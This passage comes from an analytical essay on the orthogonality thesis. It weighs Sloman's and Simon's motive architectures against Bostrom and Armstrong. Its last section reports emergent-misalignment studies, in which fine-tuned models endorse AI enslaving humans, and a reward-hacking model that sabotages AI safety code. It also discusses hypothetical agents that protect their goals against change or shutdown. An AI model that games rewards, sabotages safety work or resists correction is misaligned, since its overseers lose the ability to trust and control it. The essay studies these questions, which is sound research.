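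Armstrong extends the range further by putting a captive and a captor inside one machine. The captive is intelligent, and its overriding goal is to survive. The captor is a simple monitor that erases the captive unless it makes progress towards a chosen goal. The captive will then work hard at anything the monitor can measure. Whether the whole machine has the chosen goal depends on how a goal is defined. Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the combined machine meets this definition. The captive's motive to pursue the chosen goal is only derivative under Beaudoin and Sloman's distinction, because it would disappear with the threat. Armstrong looks at the outcomes the machine brings about, whereas the architectural theorists look at which mechanism produced the motive.

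His most persuasive argument uses an *Oracle*, an imagined superintelligent machine that answers questions accurately. An engineer could attach an Oracle to a human-level machine with some other goal. The human-level machine would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must therefore deny that an Oracle could be built.

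The human-level machine still has to think of useful questions and recognise a good answer, so the argument works best for goals the machine can understand. Armstrong himself concludes something similar, that people could almost certainly give a human-level machine any goal a human can comprehend.

Armstrong also considers the idea that all superintelligent machines built by people would converge on the same few goals. The builders would have their own goals and would try to stop their machines from drifting away from those goals. Convergence would require nearly all these attempts to fail, including those by builders who expected the problem and took precautions. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that the argument is weaker against the more modest possibility that some large categories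 of goals are out of reach.

### Hume's point as a claim about parts

Sloman had also appealed to Hume in the 2009 note that describes the robot with the copying mechanism. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Sloman takes this to mean that beliefs and reasoning skills, however extensive, will not produce action without a further selection mechanism. For example, a machine might know the position of every object in a house and be able to work out how to move any of them anywhere. It would still stay where it is if nothing in it selected an arrangement to bring about, because its knowledge alone does not determine which arrangement to choose.

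Sloman's version turns a claim about passions into a claim about parts, which can be very simple. In the invented version of his robot, for example, the selector only has to pick the newest desire.

Sloman had held this view since at least his 1978 book. In 2004, he called it a truism, noted by Hume, that intelligent thought and action require motivation and preferences, and added that it needs no empirical evidence. His inclusion of thought is important because even a machine that never moved would have to select something to think about, as the nursemaid does when it schedules its deliberation.

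Hume's point shows that a goal has to come from something besides beliefs and reasoning, but it doesn't show that this additional thing could be anything at all. The design of an intelligent system may still limit what can fill that role.

Sloman adds that a motive generator may come from evolution, a designer, learning or pathology, and that it works as a motive generator whatever its source. Suppose four agents check the front door every night: a woman who was born cautious, a retired caretaker who got into the habit at work, a man with a compulsion, and a robot programmed to do it. Something in each of them produces the same motive at bedtime, and each has to solve the same problem of getting downstairs in the dark.

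On Sloman's view, the robot's aim can count as its own rather than its programmer's, because the generator that produces it is now part of the robot. The generator would keep producing the motive even if the programmer forgot about it. The programmer explains how the robot got its generator, just as evolution may explain how the woman got hers.

This neutrality about origins gives the orthogonality thesis some support, because a motive need not be natural, healthy or useful to count as one. The man's compulsion is still a motive even if it benefits nobody. But the neutrality concerns only what makes something a motive generator, and does not guarantee that every generator someone can describe could arise. Origins may also help to predict what an agent will want. Bostrom thinks a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes much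 further and rejects an absolute separation of intelligence and values, partly because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

### Simon on reason and ends

Simon came to a similar view of reason by studying city budgets. According to *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024), he wrote an undergraduate paper on how the Milwaukee city government divided scarce funds between competing aims, and realised that choices of value determined what the facts meant. For instance, a report of ten broken swings is a reason to spend money on playgrounds only if someone values children's play.

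In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976), Simon defined behaviour as substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions and constraints. He pointed out that, by this definition, the rationality of behaviour depends on nothing about the actor except their goals. To judge whether a chess move is substantively rational, an observer needs to know the position and whether the player wants to win, draw or let a child win.

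*Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) states the principle more generally. In a passage that Spender quotes, Simon says that reason can operate only after it has received premises. When someone uses reason to choose a course of action, the premises must include facts about the world and "a set of should's, or values to be achieved". Logic cannot justify these values without introducing others. For example, someone might argue that a council should mend the swings because children should have somewhere to play, and that they should have somewhere to play because they should be healthy. Simon therefore calls reason "wholly instrumental". In a passage that Boris Smus quotes in *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, he adds that reason "cannot tell us where to go" and can at best show us how to get there.

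Simon denies that reason can choose ends at all, which is in one respect a bolder claim than Bostrom's. Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at means-ends reasoning and allows that reason in some richer sense might constrain an agent's ends. But Simon's regress argument is about what reasoning can justify, so we can't infer from it which values a highly intelligent being could actually have.

One of Simon's programs, the General Problem Solver, had separated ends from means 25 years earlier. The user supplied the goal, and the program only searched for a way to reach it. Neisser's objection about single goals fits this program well, but the program could also plan for different goals, one at a time.

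### One planner and two generators

If an agent's goals and its planning come from separate parts, a designer should be able to replace the part that produces the goals and keep the planner. An invented robot shows how this would work. The robot works in a room with 20 books and a bookcase with a glass door. It has one arm, so it cannot open the door while it is holding a book. An engineer can install either of two motive generators:

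- The *tidying generator* produces a motive whenever the robot sees a book on the floor. The motive is that the book should be in the bookcase.
- The *emptying generator* produces a motive whenever the robot sees a book in the bookcase. The motive is that the book should be on the floor.

The engineer starts with the tidying generator, and the robot sees a book on the floor by the window. Its planner works backwards from the goal of having the book in the bookcase. To put the book there, the robot must be holding it in front of an open door. The robot cannot open the door while holding a book, so the planner puts opening the door first. The robot opens the door, fetches the book and puts it on a shelf.

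The engineer then replaces the generator with the emptying one and leaves the planner unchanged. The robot now sees the book in the bookcase, and its planner works backwards from the goal of having the book on the floor. The robot must be holding the book to put it down, and it can take hold of the book only if the door is open and its hand is free. If someone has closed the door, the robot opens it, takes the book out and puts it on the floor. The planner uses the same knowledge of doors and hands to reverse the robot's earlier work.

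The engineer can also improve the planner without changing the generator. A better planner might find that the robot can carry five books at a time on a tray and so move 20 books in four trips.

| | Tidying generator | Emptying generator |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | Puts 20 books in the bookcase in 20 trips | Puts 20 books on the floor in 20 trips |
| Planner that uses the tray | Puts 20 books in the bookcase in 4 trips | Puts 20 books on the floor in 4 trips |

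All four combinations work, so in this small corner of Bostrom's graph, skill and goals do vary independently. The argument behind the example has four steps:

1. An agent acts only if some mechanism in it selects something to bring about.
2. In some designs, a motive generator supplies the candidates and a separate planner works out how to achieve them.
3. The planner uses the same methods whichever generator the motive came from.
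4. In such a design, therefore, a designer can change the agent's final goals by replacing its generator, without making it any worse at planning.

Getting from here to the orthogonality thesis requires the further premise that the replacement would work for nearly any goal at nearly any level of intelligence. The robot provides very little support for that premise. Both its generators produce motives about where books are, which its planner can already represent. If the engineer installed a generator that produced the motive of making the room look cheerful, the planner could not determine what would count as cheerful or which action would help. The engineer could add the necessary concepts, but that would mean changing the planner too. The General Problem Solver had the same limitation. A user could give it a goal only if the program's notation could express that goal and its operations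 could reduce the differences between the current state and the goal.

The table also covers only two levels of skill, both far below a person's. It doesn't show that goals and planning would stay this separate in a mind that could examine and criticise its own motives.

This is why Armstrong's paper adds to the architectural argument. His Oracle is in effect an extremely skilled planner that any suitable generator could use, and with his burden-shifting argument he tries to cover nearly every goal. If these arguments succeed, they supply much of the missing premise.

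The orthogonality thesis could be true even if motive generators were not separate parts. It requires only that an agent with each combination of goals and intelligence could exist, even if a builder had to design each one from scratch. Separable generators would make the thesis easier to believe, but they would not prove it.

Whether an agent can keep a goal also depends on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. Suppose a library's staff reprogram any robot they catch emptying the shelves. A robot with that goal would not keep it for long in the library, but might keep it indefinitely in an abandoned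 warehouse. This example counts against only the strong version, as does a robot whose environment gives it a good reason to change its own goals.

### Did the earlier work foreshadow the thesis?

The claim that the architectural theories foreshadowed the orthogonality thesis could mean that they resemble it, came before it, or influenced it.

Sloman's 2009 note resembles Bostrom's thesis most closely. Both writers use Hume to argue that intelligence needs goals from another source, and both allow an agent to have goals that do it no good. The 1981 paper resembles the thesis much less. In their abstract, Sloman and Croucher mention motive generators only to explain how motives disturb one another, and do not say that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In 1990 and 2004, Sloman summarised the paper's argument as one about how emotional states arise. The 1981 paper therefore contains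 an idea that is useful in an argument for independence, but does not make that argument.

Even the 2009 note differs from Bostrom's paper in important ways. Bostrom's examples are mostly agents with one overriding goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, whereas Beaudoin and Sloman insisted that people have many independent motives. A point on Bostrom's graph can represent a set of motives, but the graph doesn't show how they compete. Bostrom and Sloman also expected different things of an agent that can change itself. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. In his 1978 book, Sloman imagined a robot that revised its goals until its designers might not recognise them. That robot might fit one of the exceptions Bostrom lists, an agent whose final goals include becoming a different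 kind of agent.

Sloman's note appeared three years before Bostrom's paper, but the idea that reasoning cannot supply its own ends goes back at least to Hume's *Treatise* of 1739. It was also familiar in AI. Sloman's book and Simon's lectures had versions of it, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, discussed in *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* (1989) how far a theory needs to separate beliefs from desires, a question he traced to Hume.

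Armstrong credits Bostrom with the broader claim that nearly any goal could go with nearly any level of intelligence. Bostrom had published an instance of it well before 2009. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Sloman anticipated part of the reasoning in the 2012 paper, but there is no good case that he stated the thesis first.

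There is no documented influence of this earlier work on Bostrom or Armstrong. Neither Bostrom's 2012 paper nor Armstrong's 2013 paper cites Sloman, Croucher or Simon, or mentions them in its acknowledgements. Within the earlier tradition, by contrast, writers acknowledged their influences explicitly, as when Sloman credited Simon. Some indirect influence remains possible, since ideas also spread through teaching and conversation. But Bostrom and Armstrong could have taken the separation of reason from motive directly from Hume, as Sloman did. Bostrom discusses Hume's theory of motivation, and Armstrong compares the thesis with Hume's view and lists the *Treatise* among his references.

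## Where motives depend on the rest of the mind

The engineer could easily swap the bookcase robot's generators because its planner already had what it needed to handle either kind of motive. Motives are harder to swap in other minds. According to the architectural theories, an agent can have only motives it can represent, its motives may compete without a common scale, learning can alter what produces them, and a motive must get attention before it can guide deliberate action. Each of these points makes it harder to separate goals from intelligence. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can answer all four, but some answers concede more than others.

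### Wanting what a mind can represent

Sloman points out that not every species can have a long-term desire for revenge against a particular individual for a particular action, which may lie dormant much of the time. Wasps, for example, will sting someone who disturbs their nest, but they cannot spend a week wanting to sting a particular gardener for having disturbed it.

A desire for revenge depends on many other mental abilities. The avenger has to recognise the same individual again, remember the offence and connect the two. It has to represent a future in which that individual suffers because of the offence, since otherwise the motive is only dislike. It also has to store all this when nothing around it is relevant. The forms of representation a mind can use also limit the conflicts it can have, which is why a person can be torn between revenge and a promise to forgive but a wasp cannot.

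The defender can accept all this, because Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for minds too simple to hold complicated motives. A mind that can represent more things can have more motives, but it doesn't have to have any particular one. For example, a judge may understand revenge better than most people who seek it, yet not want it.

This reply is good but leaves two problems for anyone trying to install a motive. First, a machine could be an excellent chemist and have no concept of a person, so an engineer who wanted to give it a grudge would have to teach it a lot about people beforehand. Second, learning can destroy a concept that a motive depends on. Suppose an eighteenth-century robot has the final goal of collecting phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. When it learns modern chemistry, it will discover that there is no phlogiston to collect.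 Peter de Blanc discussed this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A designer could try to state the goal in terms that better science will not overturn, but would have to know in advance which terms those are.

### Several motives and no common scale

The orthogonality thesis pairs a level of intelligence with a final goal. But someone who has no common scale for comparing health and friendship has no single final goal and no rule that settles every conflict.

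The defender can treat the person's whole pattern of preferences as the goal. In the earlier example of the runs and the friend, suppose the long run scores 8 for health and 2 for friendship, the short run 5 and 2, the dinner 1 and 9, and the drink 1 and 5. An agent might prefer one option to another only if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. It would then rank neither run above or below either meeting with the friend. This pattern is definite, and a much more intelligent agent could have it too.

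Some defenders would go further and argue that intelligence pushes an agent towards a single scale, because gaps in its preferences can leave it worse off. The agent above might swap the dinner for the long run, and then the long run for the drink, since it has no preference in either case. It would end up with the drink, even though it prefers the dinner it gave up. But it can avoid this without a common scale by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Elliott Thornley described such a policy in his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*.

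This stronger reply also weakens the thesis, because if greater intelligence makes an agent's motives fit a single scale, then intelligence affects at least the form of the agent's goals. It might still leave the content of those goals open, since the agent could give health and friendship any relative weights.

### When learning changes what an agent wants

In Sloman's designs, learning can alter generators and comparators, so an agent that becomes more capable may also want different things. Some of these changes are compatible with the thesis. A girl who learns the piano to please her father acquires new subgoals, such as getting bar 12 right. But if she comes to love the music for its own sake, she has a new non-derivative motive that she might never have had without learning to play.

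The usual reply is Bostrom's point that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It can still compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually produce fewer, so it keeps its goal.

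Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker calculates that surrender will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a machine built to make paperclips could not just realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason must have had a different goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. That answer is reasonable if the machine's design includes a measure of worthiness. But if the only evidence for the measure is that the machine switched, the answer makes it true by definition that final goals never change in this way, and it explains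 as little as saying that a paperweight stays where it is because it is rewarded for doing so.

The reply also assumes that an agent decides whether its goals will change. A man who looks after a friend's dog for a month may find that he cannot bear to give it back, though he never decided to become attached. The attachment structures in the 1996 account of grief build up in much the same way. A more intelligent agent might foresee the attachment and refuse the dog, but to protect all its goals it would have to monitor and control every process that could alter its generators. A safer defence is that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, so an agent whose goals change as it learns occupies different points on Bostrom's graph at different times.

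### What gets attention and what matters

Suppose two robot porters in a block of flats have the same generators and the same comparator, which puts residents' calls ahead of polishing the floor. While they are polishing, the first porter's attention filter has a threshold of 2 and the second's has a threshold of 6. A resident's call with an insistence of 4 gets past the first porter's filter but not the second's, so only the first porter answers. An observer who watched them for a month might conclude that the second porter cares more about floors than about people. If an engineer then gave the second porter enough processing capacity to do without the filter, it would start answering calls, and the observer might think its goals had changed.

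The porter's goals have arguably changed under Armstrong's outcome-based definition. If goals are instead the motives an agent holds for their own sake, the porter has the same goals as before and now serves them better. A defender of the thesis should prefer this second description and count the filter as part of the porter's intelligence.

That works if the agent has a ranking that the filter sometimes frustrates. But if the agent hasn't ranked two motives, the filter may in effect rank them. Someone with no settled preference between running and seeing friends might run every evening for years because thoughts of running are more insistent. An observer would need to know about this person's attention as well as their values to predict how they will live.

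Häggström suggests that a heroin addict who robs his mother is among the humans who come closest to the paperclip maker's dedication. But in Beaudoin and Sloman's theory, an insistent motive can reach the planner without being assessed, so the addict's wish for heroin could be extremely insistent and still rank below his mother's welfare. He might then be glad to lose the craving, whereas the paperclip maker would normally resist losing its interest in paperclips.

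### Müller and Cannon on reflection

Paperclip makers of this kind never consider whether paperclips are worth making. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that a generally intelligent agent could be expected to reflect on its goals. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They think a machine would need this ability to reconsider what it is trying to do in order to threaten humanity, because a program that considers only moves on a board is harmless however well it plays.

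Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent, but would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason for this limit.

Häggström replies that the program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad without being led to accept that it is. Greater intelligence need not make it agree, any more than it would make it agree that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same. This reply depends on "bad" having no meaning independent of the program's goal. The reply would fail if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on, and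 Häggström leaves some questions about moral realism unsettled.

The architectural theories suggest a different answer. The adult can decide to let the child win because he already cares about the child's enjoyment as well as winning. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A mind that wanted only to win at Go would have nothing to weigh against winning, however well it reflected. If it had several motives, it might well revise its goals, but how it revised them would depend on what else it cared about. A cruel man who sometimes felt pity could reflect on the conflict and decide to suppress the pity.

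*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) treats the ability to question goals as a separate part of a design. It defines intelligence as optimising for a goal, and wisdom as governing that optimisation, partly by assessing whether the goal is worth pursuing. The two might share computations and still be separable in the architecture. But a wisdom component would need standards for judging goals, so the designer would still have to decide where those standards came from.

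### Goertzel on possibility and likelihood

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that it matters whether every combination of intelligence and final goals is possible in principle. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he debated the point with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI. Goertzel proposed an *interdependency thesis*, that levels of intelligence in the real world are highly correlated with particular probability distributions over final goals. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the decimals of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic goal.

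Goertzel's thesis and Bostrom's could both be true, since even a strong correlation would leave the unlikely combinations possible.

Muehlhauser appealed to goal protection and could not see why an intelligent system would decide that its goal was stupid. He suggested talking about *optimisation power*, roughly the ability to shape the world to fit one's preferences, whatever they are. Goertzel replied that seeing a superhuman mind mainly in these terms was like a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power".

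Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, adds that some kinds of intelligence may suit some kinds of goals better than others, which is close to the point about representation. He also argues that real machines will not be a random sample of possible minds, because people will build, teach and work with them. He doubts that the most powerful machines would protect their goals. A machine that may build any successor has more designs to choose from than one whose successors must share its goals, so it might outcompete it. This counts against the usual reply about goal protection only if machines compete in this way, which Goertzel considers unlikely.

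Goertzel is right to separate possibility from likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise argues that inferring likelihood from possibility overstates the chance of hostile AI. But Goertzel gives little reason to think that the correlation would favour human beings, and he admits that he cannot fully justify his intuition that a well-raised machine would be benevolent. The case for caution can also rest on a weaker claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis as roughly the claim that making a system very capable does not guarantee any particular final goals, such as human welfare. Goertzel's correlation could be quite strong without providing that guarantee.

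### Sloman on Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" gave robots three laws. A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov imagined engineers building the laws in so deeply that a robot could not break them. A researcher at the University of Memphis asked several roboticists whether this could be done, and the university's page *The 3 Laws of Robotics* reproduces their replies, including Sloman's.

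Sloman's main objection to Asimov's laws was moral. He thought they expressed "a form of racialism or speciesism". He saw no reason to subject a robot to different ethical laws if it was as intelligent as a person, had been around as long and had as many friends and dependants. He thought building Asimov's laws into robots would be unethical in some cases.

He also thought the laws were too vague to implement easily. A parent who forcibly stops a child from doing something dangerous may be behaving well, although the same act by a stranger might count as harm. Preventing harm to one person can harm another, and the laws include no rule for resolving such conflicts.

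This vagueness limits how far a designer can fix a robot's motives in advance. A law against harm can exclude a plan only if some other part of the robot classifies the plan as harmful. Suppose the robot at first counts only physical injuries as harm, and later learns that humiliation hurts people too. Its law is worded the same but now excludes some practical jokes. To keep the motive constant, the designer would also have to freeze the robot's understanding of harm, which would make it less intelligent about people.

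Sloman favoured educating and socialising machines with humanlike intelligence by whatever methods could stop people from becoming monsters. Such methods suit a robot whose motive generators can change with experience, but they give its designer less assurance than an unbreakable law would.

Sloman also wrote that more intelligent machines would be less likely to act out of religious intolerance, nationalism, greed or sadism, because they would have "far better goals to pursue". This is hard to reconcile with his view that beliefs and reasoning skills do not supply motives. The prediction is most plausible for motives that rest on false beliefs. Someone who hates a group because he thinks they poisoned a well has less reason to hate them once he learns they did not. But someone can enjoy cruelty without making any mistake that greater intelligence would correct.

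Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College, who answered the same enquiry, doubted that engineers could hardwire such laws. If a robot's behaviour emerges from many lower-level systems, its designers do not know the internal language they would have to write the laws in. He compared the task to using brain surgery to stop people from breaking the law.

### Goals in trained networks

Neural networks have the problem Blank described. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody writes a desire store into the network. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models because they absorb human values along with knowledge. It argues that any intelligence would face far too many possibilities without values to pick out what is relevant. Even 24 yes-or-no considerations have more than 16 million combinations.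 But a sense of relevance can serve opposite goals, since a locksmith and a burglar notice much the same things about a lock. The paper also holds that a language model's goals come from its users' prompts, which suggests that one model could work for either side of a dispute.

Researchers can look for separable goals by changing part of a network and seeing what else changes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. By altering these, they could partly redirect the mouse to a place they chose, while the network still steered it through the maze.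 The network therefore had something like a replaceable goal part, although other parts also carried information about the goal.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistent values in language models. They repeatedly made models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ². In their formula, the probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

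Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average scores are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The scores fitted the choices of more capable models better. Circular preferences also became rarer with scale, and had a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. Different models' values grew more alike as capability increased, perhaps because the models had learned from much the same text. These results suggest that capability and values are related in practice, but they do not show that a capable model must have these values. Mazeika and colleagues used further training to move one model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

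The trend towards coherence may also be weaker evidence about values than it seems. A model that chose at random would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. Small models might therefore look incoherent partly because they misunderstand the questions. Forced choices also hide the gaps that Beaudoin and Sloman described, since a model cannot answer that two outcomes are unranked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reported that apparent preferences between people of different nationalities changed depending on whether the prompt allowed a neutral answer.

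*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes a different kind of dependence. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, or fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. Then they asked it about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers expressed views such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

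Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found a direction in one model's internal activity. Removing that direction from other models, including some trained on different data, suppressed the behaviour. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good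 behaviour.

These results support independence in principle, because after a little training the models had very different apparent aims but could still answer coherently. But coherence is a weak measure of intelligence, and a better test would compare the models on hard problems before and after the training. The results also show that a trainer may be unable to change one motive without changing others. In Sloman's terms, training on flawed code seems to have acted on something like a generator of generators, which then affected the models' answers to questions unrelated to code.

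Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the circumstances in which a model learns can change these side effects. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly elsewhere. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12 per cent of runs. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.
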